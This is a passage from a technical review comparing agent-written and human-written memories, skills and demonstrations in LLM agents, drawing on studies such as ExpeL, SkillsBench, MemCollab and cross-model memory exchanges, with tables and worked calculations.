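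The stronger model, Qwen2.5-70B, supplied 1,799 ALFWorld logs for the same task types as the experts' 1,805, and 69% of its logs were successes, compared with 62% of the experts'. These two stores were similar enough to compare, and they gave the same result with the original model and differed by less than 2 points with the trained one. The ScienceWorld stores weren't comparable, because Qwen's held 165 logs, of which 73% were successes, while the experts' held 1,254, of which 99% were.

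The agent's own attempts were a much poorer source. All 61 first attempts at the ALFWorld tasks failed, and even after retrieving these attempts, the original model completed none of the tasks. Outside guidance matters most in this situation, because a store limited to successes would have stayed empty.

Surprisingly, the trained model's success rate rose from 30.6% without memory to 60.7% with these failed logs. Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to use its mistakes. A simpler explanation is that even a failed log contains information about the task, such as what the agent found when it opened a cupboard. The logs seem to have come from the model before its extra training, because the trained version succeeded on about 31% of these tasks without memory.

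On ScienceWorld, only 2 of the agent's 64 attempts had succeeded, and adding all 64 to the full expert store lowered the trained model's success rate from 47.9% to 29.7%. Adding them to the small expert store lowered it from 54.7% to 14.1%. The attempts probably crowded out expert logs, because the retriever compared task descriptions and returned only two logs, and an earlier attempt at the same task has exactly the same description. The agent's attempts made up 4.9% of the larger combined store, but if every prompt included one, they would have made up at least half of the retrieved logs.

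We can learn little from these tests about an agent that works for months. Ferraz and colleagues caution that the agent reused only its immediately preceding attempt, and they leave the gradual build-up of mixed experience for future work.

### Earlier comparisons

Replacing human examples with an agent's own successes dates back at least to *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments used GPT-3.5 in 2023. With fixed human examples, an agent completed 40% of ALFWorld tasks. With lessons and its own successes on similar tasks, it completed 59%. When it drew its successes at random instead, it completed only 42.5%, so most of the gain depended on choosing similar tasks.

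The same study compared lessons from different sources on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia. The agent answered 28% correctly without lessons, 32% with lessons that people wrote after studying its mistakes, and 39% with lessons that GPT-4 distilled from its experience. When GPT-3.5, the agent's own model, wrote the lessons instead, the score was 32%, the same as with the human-written ones. The advantage therefore came from having a stronger model write the lessons, not from having the agent write its own.

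Human-written examples also helped with a new type of task. Zhao and colleagues took lessons from HotpotQA and had GPT-4 adapt them for checking factual claims. The agent scored 63% without the lessons, 65% when GPT-4 adapted them without examples of the new task, and 70% when GPT-4 adapted them using human-written examples.

Results are also mixed when the model answers a single question at once instead of acting step by step. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) had models write their own examples for programming problems. Most of these examples were correct, but they tended to be too simple for the problem, and adding more than one or two sometimes lowered accuracy.

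In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), one example with a human-written explanation gave better accuracy than one with a model-written explanation. The best results came from five model-written explanations, which were easier to obtain. Comparing only those five with the single human-written explanation would wrongly suggest that the model writes better explanations.

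More examples don't always help. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), a very small study, a model solved five of nine problems whether its prompt contained ten worked examples or three broad ones. It averaged the fewest turns and software restarts with three examples tailored to the problem.

Since ExpeL, the main change has been scale. Sarukkai and colleagues started with 18 ALFWorld examples from ExpeL and let the store grow into the thousands, and Ferraz and colleagues trained models to better use what they retrieve. Neither group tried to isolate the effect of whether the agent or a human wrote the examples.

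### Why a bigger store proves little about authorship

The table checks whether the main ALFWorld comparisons held other differences constant.

| Comparison | Number of records | Task match | Length in the prompt | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarukkai and colleagues: human examples alone, or with own successes | 18 or roughly 2,600 | Closer with own successes | Up to five steps per log in both | Successes in both |
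| Ferraz and colleagues: expert or stronger model | 1,805 or 1,799 | Same task types | Whole logs, not matched | 62% or 69% successful |
| Ferraz and colleagues: expert or own first attempts | 1,805 or 61 | Own attempts were at the test tasks themselves | Whole logs, own probably longer | 62% or 0% successful |

Sarukkai and colleagues report the comparison most favourable to an agent's own logs, but it is also the most unequal. In ALFWorld, their agent retrieved six logs whichever store it used, so the prompts contained the same number of examples. But the human store held only three logs of each task type, so at least three of the six had to come from other types. The store that grew with the agent's own logs could supply six close matches. In Wordcraft, even the number of examples differed, because the agent could retrieve up to ten logs and the human store had only four or five.

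A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far coverage alone could go. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the store contains a close match for the task and 60% of the time when it doesn't, whoever wrote the records. If 18 human examples provide a close match for 45% of tasks, and 2,600 own records provide one for 95%, the success rates are:

human store: 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 60% = 73.5%

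own store: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

The calculated improvement almost exactly matches the one on ALFWorld, although the calculation assumes that authorship has no effect. The ALFWorld result is therefore what one would expect if authorship made no difference, though this doesn't prove that coverage was responsible. Xiong and colleagues' comparison of fixed and growing stores has the same problem.

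### An equal-count comparison

To isolate authorship, researchers need stores of the same size. Let S(own, N) be the success rate with N own records and S(human, N) the rate with N human-written demonstrations. If the own store then grows to L records, the total gain over the human store has two parts:

S(own, L) − S(human, N) = [S(own, N) − S(human, N)] + [S(own, L) − S(own, N)]

The first bracket is the effect of authorship and the second is the effect of growth. In Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld results, the two effects total about 16 points for N = 18. Running the agent with 18 of its own logs, three for each task type, would be an easy way to start separating them.

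In a fuller experiment, researchers would collect two successful logs for each of perhaps 200 training tasks, one by a person and one by the agent. The agent should produce its logs without human examples in its prompt, because the Wordcraft result suggests that such examples influence what it writes. The researchers would keep the human and agent logs in separate stores, use the same format for both, and match the logs for length as closely as possible. The retriever should compare only task descriptions, so that it picks logs of the same tasks from either store and the author's style can't affect the choice.

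A third store with another model's logs of the same tasks would show whether any advantage comes from the agent's own work or from LLM text in general. The researchers could also have a person rewrite the agent's logs and the agent rewrite the person's, keeping the actions unchanged, to test whether the advantage comes from the actions or the wording.

The number of test tasks also matters. With 134 tasks and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of a single result is about 3.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. With about 500 tasks per store, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points, and it is lower still if the agent attempts the same tasks with both stores.

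This design unavoidably favours the agent's own records because it can include only tasks the agent solved, which leaves out those where a person's method would help most. The researchers should therefore report how many tasks the agent failed and test separately whether human demonstrations of those tasks improve its performance. They should also check requirements that the success signal doesn't cover, such as the delivery date, since two memory stores could produce equal success rates but differ on those requirements.

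## Do tools and skills written by an agent work as well as human-written ones?

Skills that a model writes before anyone has solved the task don't reliably help. In one large benchmark they lowered success for all three agents tested, while skills that people had selected and checked raised it. In another study, model-written skills slightly outperformed handcrafted ones. Skills written after a verified success might do better, but there is much less evidence about them.

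### From a solved task to a skill

Suppose a shopping agent has just bought a laptop for under $1000. Its log contains the product, price limit and delivery address. The model turns the log into a program by replacing these details with parameters, giving something like buy(item, max_price, address). The software saves the program with a short description. When a customer later asks for a phone under $500, the retriever finds the description and the agent calls the program instead of working out every click again. A larger program could call it twice to buy a laptop and a matching bag.

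Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, define a skill by four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the rule for when to stop, and R is the interface (the skill's name, parameters and results). The laptop log supplies only the procedure, so the model has to guess the rest. It also has to guess whether the same steps work on other shopping sites, and a single success is weak evidence that they do.

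Voyager, the Minecraft agent that stored its routines as JavaScript, is an early example. It set itself increasingly difficult tasks, and when it succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate skill. Jiang and colleagues list its success signal as self-verification, so the agent's own checks determined which skills entered the library.

Many current coding agents use Anthropic's Agent Skills format, in which each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. This file has a name, a one-line description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent uses the description to decide whether the skill is relevant. Anthropic publishes a skill called skill-creator that guides an agent through writing new ones, so an agent can write a skill in one session and load it in the next.

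### Skills written before the task is solved

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, geoscience and manufacturing. Each task has written instructions, a sealed computing environment, a set of curated skills and a test script. An attempt passes only if it meets every condition in the script, and no language model judges the result.

In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they passed 1.9% of attempts, often because they invented their own statistical method. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a curated skill that specified the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for fitting it. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, although they lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

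The choice of tasks and skills favoured this result. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and the skills came from the top quarter of public ones by quality. They averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. Some public skills are harmful. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious ones in a major marketplace.

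Curated skills also aren't necessarily human-written. Li and colleagues required people to write the task instructions, but their rules for skills concerned accuracy and generality, so a model may have drafted some skills before a person checked them.

The researchers tested self-generated skills in two separate sessions. In the first, a creator agent received the task and skill-creator, but not the task's curated skills. It could inspect the environment but was told not to solve the task directly. It then wrote one or more skills. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills but without seeing the creator's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

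| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with curated skills. A few attempts with self-generated skills were missing. Even if the researchers counted them all as failures, that would explain only about 1 point of the drop for Claude Code and Codex and 3 for Gemini CLI.

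An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, reported an average drop of only 1.3 points across five combinations of agent and model. In that version, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task in the same session, so anything it learned while writing was still in its context. The models and some of the tasks also changed between versions, so the larger drop doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

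### Why the self-generated skills did badly

Li and colleagues looked for causes by reading logs from tasks with especially large differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI attempts they checked, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills.

If agents ignored the skills this often throughout the benchmark, the skills couldn't have caused the 11.3-point drop. Suppose an ignored skill has no effect and Codex used its skills in only 2 of every 12 attempts. The rate in those attempts would have had to fall by six times 11.3 points, or about 68 points, but the rate without skills was only 46.8%. Either the checked attempts were unrepresentative, which is likely given how the researchers chose them, or something else differed between the runs.

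Another problem for Claude Code was that its two sessions ran one after the other within a single attempt. In a task about converting a 3D model, the creator produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because the creator wasn't supposed to solve the task. The attempt ended while the creator was still writing the skill. Claude Code passed this task both with no skills and with curated ones, so the failure came from the test procedure, not a lack of knowledge.

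Some generated skills contained mistakes that the second agent followed. One stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. However, the researchers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the task may have been ambiguous.

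The clearest win for a self-generated skill was on a task to fix a web page whose elements moved around. The agent passed every attempt with its own skill and none with the curated one. But the creator had written the skill inside the test environment, and it listed the exact components to fix and every element the test would check, so it would have been little use on another page.

These cases make the size of the drop hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it combines the effects of skill quality, failures to find the skills, and interference between the two sessions. The experiment is stronger evidence that telling an agent to write itself a skill first is a poor strategy than that the agent's skills are bad.

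### When model-written skills win

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, compared two versions of each of 22 skills on 382 workplace tasks. They adapted the handcrafted version from public sources and had a leading LLM draft the other. Thirteen models then attempted each task in a single reply, with no tools or retries. The table averages the results over the models.

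| Skill in the prompt | Tasks with every test passed (%) | Average share of tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| Handcrafted | 34.1 | 58.6 |
| LLM-written | 36.8 | 59.6 |

On the stricter measure, LLM-written skills beat handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models, by 2.6 points on average. With partial credit, the difference was only about a point.

The handcrafted skills were also easy to beat, because they were barely better than no skill. Belikova and colleagues report that skills improved full success by 2.8 points on average, but this figure uses the better version for each model.

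The two versions differed in scope as well as author. The handcrafted skill for SQL, a language for querying databases, covers only reading an unfamiliar database and converting it to another format. The LLM-written version is a general reference with sections on queries, speed and software libraries, so it was probably relevant to more of the tasks. An LLM also drafted 288 of the tasks, which people then reviewed. This may have favoured LLM-written skills if the tasks and skills drew on the same ideas of how to do the work.

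The LLM-written skills weren't records of the agents' own experience either. When a small model used a reference drafted by a leading one, it benefited from another model's knowledge. The result shows that a model can write a useful skill, but it doesn't show that an agent can write a better skill for itself than a person can.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, more deliberately separated the model that writes a skill from the model that uses it. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks, of which 123 depend on a code repository and 64 on long documents. Six models wrote skills from these repositories and documents using five methods, and a single model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the skills to attempt the tasks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

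With no skill, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. Some combinations of method and skill-writing model did better. For example, skills that GPT-5 wrote with EvoSkill raised the result on document tasks to 31.2%, or 20 tasks instead of 15.

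Which model wrote the skills seems to have mattered more than which method it used. With every method, skills written by Qwen3.6-Plus scored at least as well as using no skill, while skills written by MiniMax-M2.7 scored worse. But each overall score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The study didn't compare generated skills with human-written ones, so it can't show which work better.

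### Before or after a success

These weak results seem to conflict with the large gains from an agent's own successful plans. A likely reason for the difference is that a stored plan has usually passed a check before the agent reuses it. In Li and colleagues' study, the agents that wrote the skills had to write instructions for a task they hadn't solved, and nobody tested the instructions before the next agent received them. Writing a guide also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, such as which statistical method flood experts use.

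The way Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark offers some support for this explanation. For each candidate task, they generated a reference skill and revised it repeatedly using test results. If the task still couldn't be solved with that skill, they sent the task back for changes. Models could therefore produce working skills for these tasks when they had feedback, even though skills written without it rarely helped. However, a skill revised against one task's tests may contain the answer to that task and nothing useful for others.

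Belikova and colleagues provide a better test of reuse. They had five systems revise handcrafted skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations, using logs of earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the average share of tests passed on new tasks, compared with the original skills.

| System | Revised using one task | Revised using five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | +0.4 | +8.3 |
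| Hermes | −1.4 | +18.0 |
| Memento | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | −2.7 | −3.9 |

Revising a skill after one task made little difference on average, while revising it after five helped two of the systems considerably. After one task, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on the task it had learned from but lost 2.7 on new ones, which shows that a skill can fit its source too closely. These skills have mixed authorship because people wrote the originals, and the logs included failures, so the experiment shows that experience can improve a skill but doesn't isolate the effect of a success check.

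To do that, researchers could have the same agent write a skill for each type of task at different points:

| When the agent writes the skill | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Before attempting the task | The instructions and environment |
| After an attempt chosen at random | The log, but not the test result |
| After a verified success | The log and the fact that it passed |

The comparison should include only tasks that the agent can solve at least sometimes, since otherwise the verified successes would come from easier tasks. The researchers would then test each skill on new tasks of the same type, in a clean environment, with its full text in the prompt so that the agent always saw it. If skills written after a random attempt worked better than skills written beforehand, the gain would come from experience. If skills written after a verified success worked better still, the further gain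 would come from checking that the attempt had succeeded.

Two more conditions would connect the results to the rest of the evidence. In one, the agent would get the unedited log of the successful attempt, to show whether turning the log into a skill helps or loses something. In the other, the agent would get a skill that a person wrote after solving the same task. An agent with no skill should also get extra attempts, with as much computation as the others used to write their skills.

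### Do agents reuse their skills?

A stored skill is useful only if it helps with later tasks, and SkillsBench doesn't test that, because each self-generated skill was used only on the task it was written for. Zhou and colleagues come closer. In one part of their benchmark, the model has to write a library of skills from a repository before it knows what the tasks will be. These libraries generally helped less than skills written for a known task, and some led to worse results than using no skill. An agent that builds a library from past work also has to guess what it will need.

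A skill can also be too specific to the job that produced it. Belikova and colleagues revised the PDF skill separately for project managers, who mostly summarise documents, and data scientists, who extract data from them. The revisions improved results by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 points for data scientists. Swapping the two versions lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The retriever could easily return the wrong version, since both are about PDF files.

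An agent may have the right skill and not follow it. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of agent and model on about 1,000 tasks based on 500 public skills. An LLM scored how well each agent followed the skill's instructions, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 88.0, while four other models scored between about 57 and 60. Self-written skills could therefore be numerous in a store and retrieved often but still have limited influence on some agents, which the use share alone wouldn't reveal.

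### When the interface changes

A skill that once worked can stop working when the software it depends on changes. One of Shaposhnikov and colleagues' tasks gives the agent a script that downloads models and uploads data to the website Hugging Face. The script no longer works because it uses the command huggingface-cli, which is now called hf. The accompanying skill explains the new command. This is a constructed example and doesn't show how often such failures happen, but any agent that stores programs for months could face the same problem.

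When a command changes, a stored program that uses it fails every time the agent calls it until someone updates the code. An agent following written instructions might notice the error and look up the new command. Changes that produce no error are more dangerous. If a shopping site starts listing prices without tax, a stored program for finding laptops under $1000 will still return results, but some will be over the customer's budget once tax is added.

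A good record of past success can delay the discovery. One of the deletion rules that Xiong and colleagues tested removes a record when its average success falls to 70% or below. Suppose a program has worked 100 times in a row before an interface change makes it fail every time. The rule removes it after k failures, where:

100 / (100 + k) ≤ 0.7

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 43, so the software would delete the program only after 43 failures. If the rule counted only the last ten uses, three failures would be enough. The software could also store the version of the interface with each program and rerun a known task whenever that version changes.

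Human-written skills become outdated too, but software maintainers know when they have changed something and can update the documentation. An agent's own records can't reflect a change until the agent has encountered it. If the store holds 50 of the agent's scripts with the old Hugging Face command and one maintained skill with the new one, the retriever may fill the prompt with outdated examples when the agent most needs the human-written instructions.

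## Do memories carry the habits of the model that wrote them?

Memories probably do carry the habits of the model that wrote them, but the effect seems small between models of similar ability. The largest reported losses occurred when small models received notes based on a much larger model's work. When researchers swapped memories between more closely matched models, models did better with their own memories by about one or two points in one study and by almost nothing in another. Some models did better with another model's memories.

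Any habits that records carry from the model that wrote them are easy to overlook while that model also reads them. They become a practical problem when an operator replaces the agent's model but keeps the memory store.

### Notes from a larger model

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, describe an agent's log as a mixture of two things:

τ = f(s, b)

Here τ is the log, s is the reasoning the task requires, and b is whatever the model adds by habit, such as a favourite method or shortcut. For example, two models might need the same formula to solve a geometry problem, but one writes a program immediately while the other does the algebra first. If a note distilled from the log includes b as well as s, a different model that uses the note gets advice suited to how the original model works.

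The equation is a hypothesis. Chang and colleagues didn't measure s or b, but inferred that b exists from what happened when they gave one model notes from another model's logs. The notes were general templates for solving a type of problem. The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B ("8B" means 8 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The agents solved mathematics problems from MATH500 and GSM8K and short programming problems from MBPP and HumanEval. The table shows accuracy in percent.

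| Model | Source of notes | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own logs | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B's logs | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.4 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 29.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Its own logs | 29.2 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
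| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B's logs | 18.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 34.1 | 36.3 |

Compared with using no notes, both small models did better on average with notes from their own logs and worse with the larger model's notes. The same notes helped the larger model, raising its average from 70.8% to 75.6%.

But Llama's own notes also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, by 9.8 points, compared with 16.4 points for the larger model's notes. More than half of the loss therefore occurred even when the notes came from Llama's own logs, perhaps because the model was poor at using notes of any kind.

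For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the difference between the two sources came from MATH500 and HumanEval. The HumanEval difference is weak evidence, because the model's accuracy on it without notes had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. On MATH500 the standard deviation was only 0.4 points, so the 9.4-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

Chang and colleagues also didn't give the 32B model notes from a smaller model's logs, so these results can't show whether the notes failed because they came from a different model or because they were too advanced for a small model.

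### Contrasting two models' attempts

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to compare different models' attempts at the same problem and keep only what separates good reasoning from bad. It works as follows:

1. Two or more models attempt a training problem, and software checks their answers.
2. The software selects a preferred log. This is the strongest model's log, unless that model failed and another succeeded, in which case it is a successful one.
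3. The strongest model compares the preferred log with each of the others. It lists the mistakes in the other log (v) and the principles that the preferred log followed (i).
4. Each principle and its matching mistake become a note, m = (enforce i; avoid v).
5. The software labels the note with the problem's category and the two models whose logs it came from.
6. When a new problem arrives, a model assigns it to a category. The retriever considers only notes from that category whose pair of logs included one by the current model, and returns those most relevant to the problem.

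In one case, the reasoning in a log treated dependent events in a probability problem as independent, while the reasoning in the preferred log accounted for earlier events. The resulting note warned against this mistake. An agent that made the same mistake on a later problem solved that problem once it had the note.

With notes from contrasting its logs with the 32B model's, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.6%, compared with 59.8% for notes from its own logs. Llama-3-8B averaged 53.9%, compared with 45.6%. The 32B model also improved, from 75.6% to 79.6% when Qwen2.5-7B was its partner and to 78.2% when Llama was. (The study's text gives Llama's accuracy on MATH500 as 74.4%, but that is its GSM8K score. Its MATH500 score was 42.4%.)

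Several of the study's results suggest that removing one model's habits explains only part of these large gains. As a control, the researchers contrasted two attempts by the same model, which can't cancel out habits that appear in both. Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 67.5%, and it scored 73.3% on HumanEval, close to the 74.4% it reached with notes from two models. But for Llama, contrasting its own attempts worked no better than ordinary notes.

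In another test on MBPP, the researchers swapped the preferred log with the other one, so the notes recommended what they should have warned against. Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.9% with these notes, compared with 57.6% with the correct order and 47.9% without notes. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having notes about the right kind of problem, even when their advice is reversed.

The rule for choosing a preferred log may even preserve habits. When both models solve a problem, the rule still selects the stronger model's log, so comparing the logs may turn a difference in style into a principle to follow. This could happen often with easy problems. Without notes, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B solved 85.4% and 93.0% of the GSM8K test problems, so at least 78.4% of the problems must have been solved by both.

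The labels for each model can't explain the main results either. When a store comes from only two models, every note has both labels and the retriever excludes none, so the labels matter only with three or more models. When Chang and colleagues added Llama's logs to the store built from the two Qwen models, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 67.0% to 66.8% for the 7B model and rose from 73.8% to 75.0% for the 32B model.

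Pairing the two small models with each other also helped both, though less than pairing them with the 32B model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.9% and Llama 49.3%. The partners therefore don't need to differ greatly in ability for pairing to help, but a stronger partner seems to add knowledge that a similar one lacks.

### Four formats for coding memories

All these problems were short exercises with one right answer. Kim and colleagues studied longer coding tasks, and first tested whether memories from one kind of task help with another, using six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot contain programming exercises, SWE-bench Verified has bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2 has command-line tasks. In ReplicationBench, agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and MLGym-Bench covers machine-learning research.

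OpenAI's GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks, judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and turned the attempts into memories in four formats. The agent could retrieve three memories from other benchmarks but none from the one it was working on. The table shows the share of tasks it solved within three attempts.

| Format | What the memory contains | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | | 52.3 |
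| Trajectory | Every command and its result, without the model's reasoning | 53.4 |
| Workflow | A goal and a reusable series of commands for reaching it | 53.8 |
| Summary | A description of the task and a paragraph on what happened and why | 54.6 |
| Insight | General advice that doesn't mention specific files | 56.0 |

The more general formats transferred better, but only slightly. The averages imply roughly 490 tasks, of which agents using the Insight format solved about 13 more than agents using the Trajectory format. The largest gain from Insights, 8.3 points on MLGym-Bench, seems to have come from a single task out of 12. When only one attempt counted, the average gain from Insights was 1.9 points instead of 3.7.

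To find out why Insights helped, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the cases where Insights turned a failure into a success. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most of it came from general working practices, such as inspecting files before editing them and testing a change before submitting it. In one case, advice from a LiveCodeBench exercise to write small, self-contained tests helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a web framework.

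Kim and colleagues also compared Insights that revealed a lot about their original task with Insights that revealed little. Those that revealed little scored only 1.1 points higher (53.4% against 52.3% on three benchmarks).

### When a memory misleads

The study identifies three ways in which a memory turned a success into a failure. Sometimes the agent followed a memory from a task that looked similar but had a different structure. Sometimes a memory about testing made the agent too confident, so it relied on superficial checks and missed part of the specification. In other cases, the agent applied a good practice where it didn't belong.

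One agent had to complete a small C++ program. It retrieved a workflow for writing a file in R, another programming language, and used its method to overwrite the C++ files without checking how they were organised. In a second case, the agent had to train a program to navigate mazes. Its memory included advice to check that all the necessary files existed before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent used this as a reason to do a quick trial run instead of the full training.

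The advice in the second case was sound, but the agent failed because it misinterpreted it. Both kinds of failure can happen even when a model uses memories it wrote itself, so a drop in performance after a transfer doesn't by itself show that one model's habits have interfered with another's work.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of improving memory retrieval. A model either selected the three most helpful memories from 20 candidates or rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the new task. On three benchmarks, agents using these methods solved 59.8% and 60.8% of tasks, respectively, within three attempts, compared with 63.0% when they retrieved the most similar memories and 58.4% with no memory. Rewriting a memory for a new task therefore doesn't necessarily make it more useful, which also matters for proposals to translate records from one model to another.

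### Exchanging memories between models

If the useful content is mostly general working practice, it should help any model. Kim and colleagues tested this by exchanging Insights between GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder. The table shows the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt on LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and ReplicationBench.

| Model doing the tasks | No memory (%) | Another model's memories (%) | Its own memories (%) |
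|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

Another model's memories were better than none in every case. In three of the four transfers, they were less useful than the model's own memories. In the fourth, Qwen3-Coder scored the same with GPT-5-mini's memories as with its own, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that transfer between models "consistently underperforms" a model's own memories. They suggest that model-specific biases may explain the lower scores.

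A simple comparison of this kind also mixes two effects. GPT-5-mini may do better with its own memories because they suit it, or because it writes better memories than DeepSeek does. If both models use both sets of memories, a crossover calculation can separate these effects. Let S(A, B) be the success rate of model A with memories from model B. Then:

own-memory advantage = ½ {[S(A, A) − S(A, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(B, A)]}

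Suppose A's memories are better than B's by 3 points for any model that uses them. This advantage adds 3 points to the first bracket and subtracts 3 from the second, so it cancels out. Differences in the two models' basic ability cancel too, because each bracket is the difference between two scores from the same model.

For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, the two brackets add up to:

(0.543 − 0.518) + (0.511 − 0.501) = 0.035

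Half of this is 0.0175, an average own-memory advantage of 1.75 points. For GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder, the sum is:

(0.543 − 0.528) + (0.413 − 0.413) = 0.015

This gives an advantage of 0.75 points. Kim and colleagues didn't exchange memories between DeepSeek and Qwen3-Coder, so the third pair is missing.

The calculation assumes that better writing helps both models equally. If it helped DeepSeek more than GPT-5-mini, its effect wouldn't cancel completely. The results also depend heavily on ReplicationBench, where GPT-5-mini solved 11.9% of tasks with its own memories and 4.8% with DeepSeek's. That gap accounts for almost all the difference between the two sources. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini did slightly better with DeepSeek's memories. Confirming an advantage this small would take many more tasks.

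Retrieval could also explain part of the advantage. The agent searches for Insights with a plan that its own model wrote, which may match that model's memories more closely. That part of the advantage would then come from finding the right memory rather than from how well the memory's content suited the model.

### A change of dataset or a change of model

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, ran a fuller exchange. Their agents searched Wikipedia to answer questions, half of which had no valid answer, for example because they relied on a false premise. The researchers combined two measures into a joint score:

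joint score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

Accuracy is the percentage of answerable questions the agent answered correctly. The acceptable ratio is the percentage of unanswerable questions where it refused to answer or asked for clarification.

The researchers tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, each with four memory systems: ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory, MemEvolve and AgentKB. Each system built its store from 200 training questions, and the agent then answered 400 new ones. On the KUQ dataset, the researchers swapped the two models' finished stores. In four of the eight cases, the model did better with the other's store than with its own.

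MemEvolve shows why the crossover calculation is useful. Both models did better with the store DeepSeek built. DeepSeek scored 47.9 with its own store and 42.9 with Qwen's, while Qwen scored 44.0 with DeepSeek's store and 38.3 with its own. DeepSeek's scores alone might look like strong evidence that memories suit the model that wrote them, but across both models the own-memory advantage was slightly negative, at −0.3 points. Averaged over the four memory systems, the advantage was only about 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero because scores with a model's own store had standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.4 points over three runs.

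Tan and colleagues also gave the models memories from a different dataset, UAQFact, and concluded that changing the dataset harms memory more than changing the model. The table shows their KUQ results, averaged over the four memory systems.

| Memory | DeepSeek-V3.2, joint score | Qwen3-235B, joint score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Own memory from KUQ | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| The other model's memory from KUQ | 43.3 | 42.8 |
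| Own memory from UAQFact | 43.6 | 40.2 |

Across the two models, changing the memory's source dataset lowered the score by 1.3 points on average, while changing the model that wrote it lowered the score by 0.2. The larger effect of the dataset depends on Qwen, because for DeepSeek, memory from another dataset was slightly better than memory from another model.

Memory in this study mostly made the agents more willing to refuse unanswerable questions, and often slightly lowered their accuracy on answerable ones. Advice to be cautious may transfer between models more easily than detailed instructions for solving a problem, so the results of this memory exchange may understate how much the writing model's habits matter in other tasks.

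### Models that gained from others' memories

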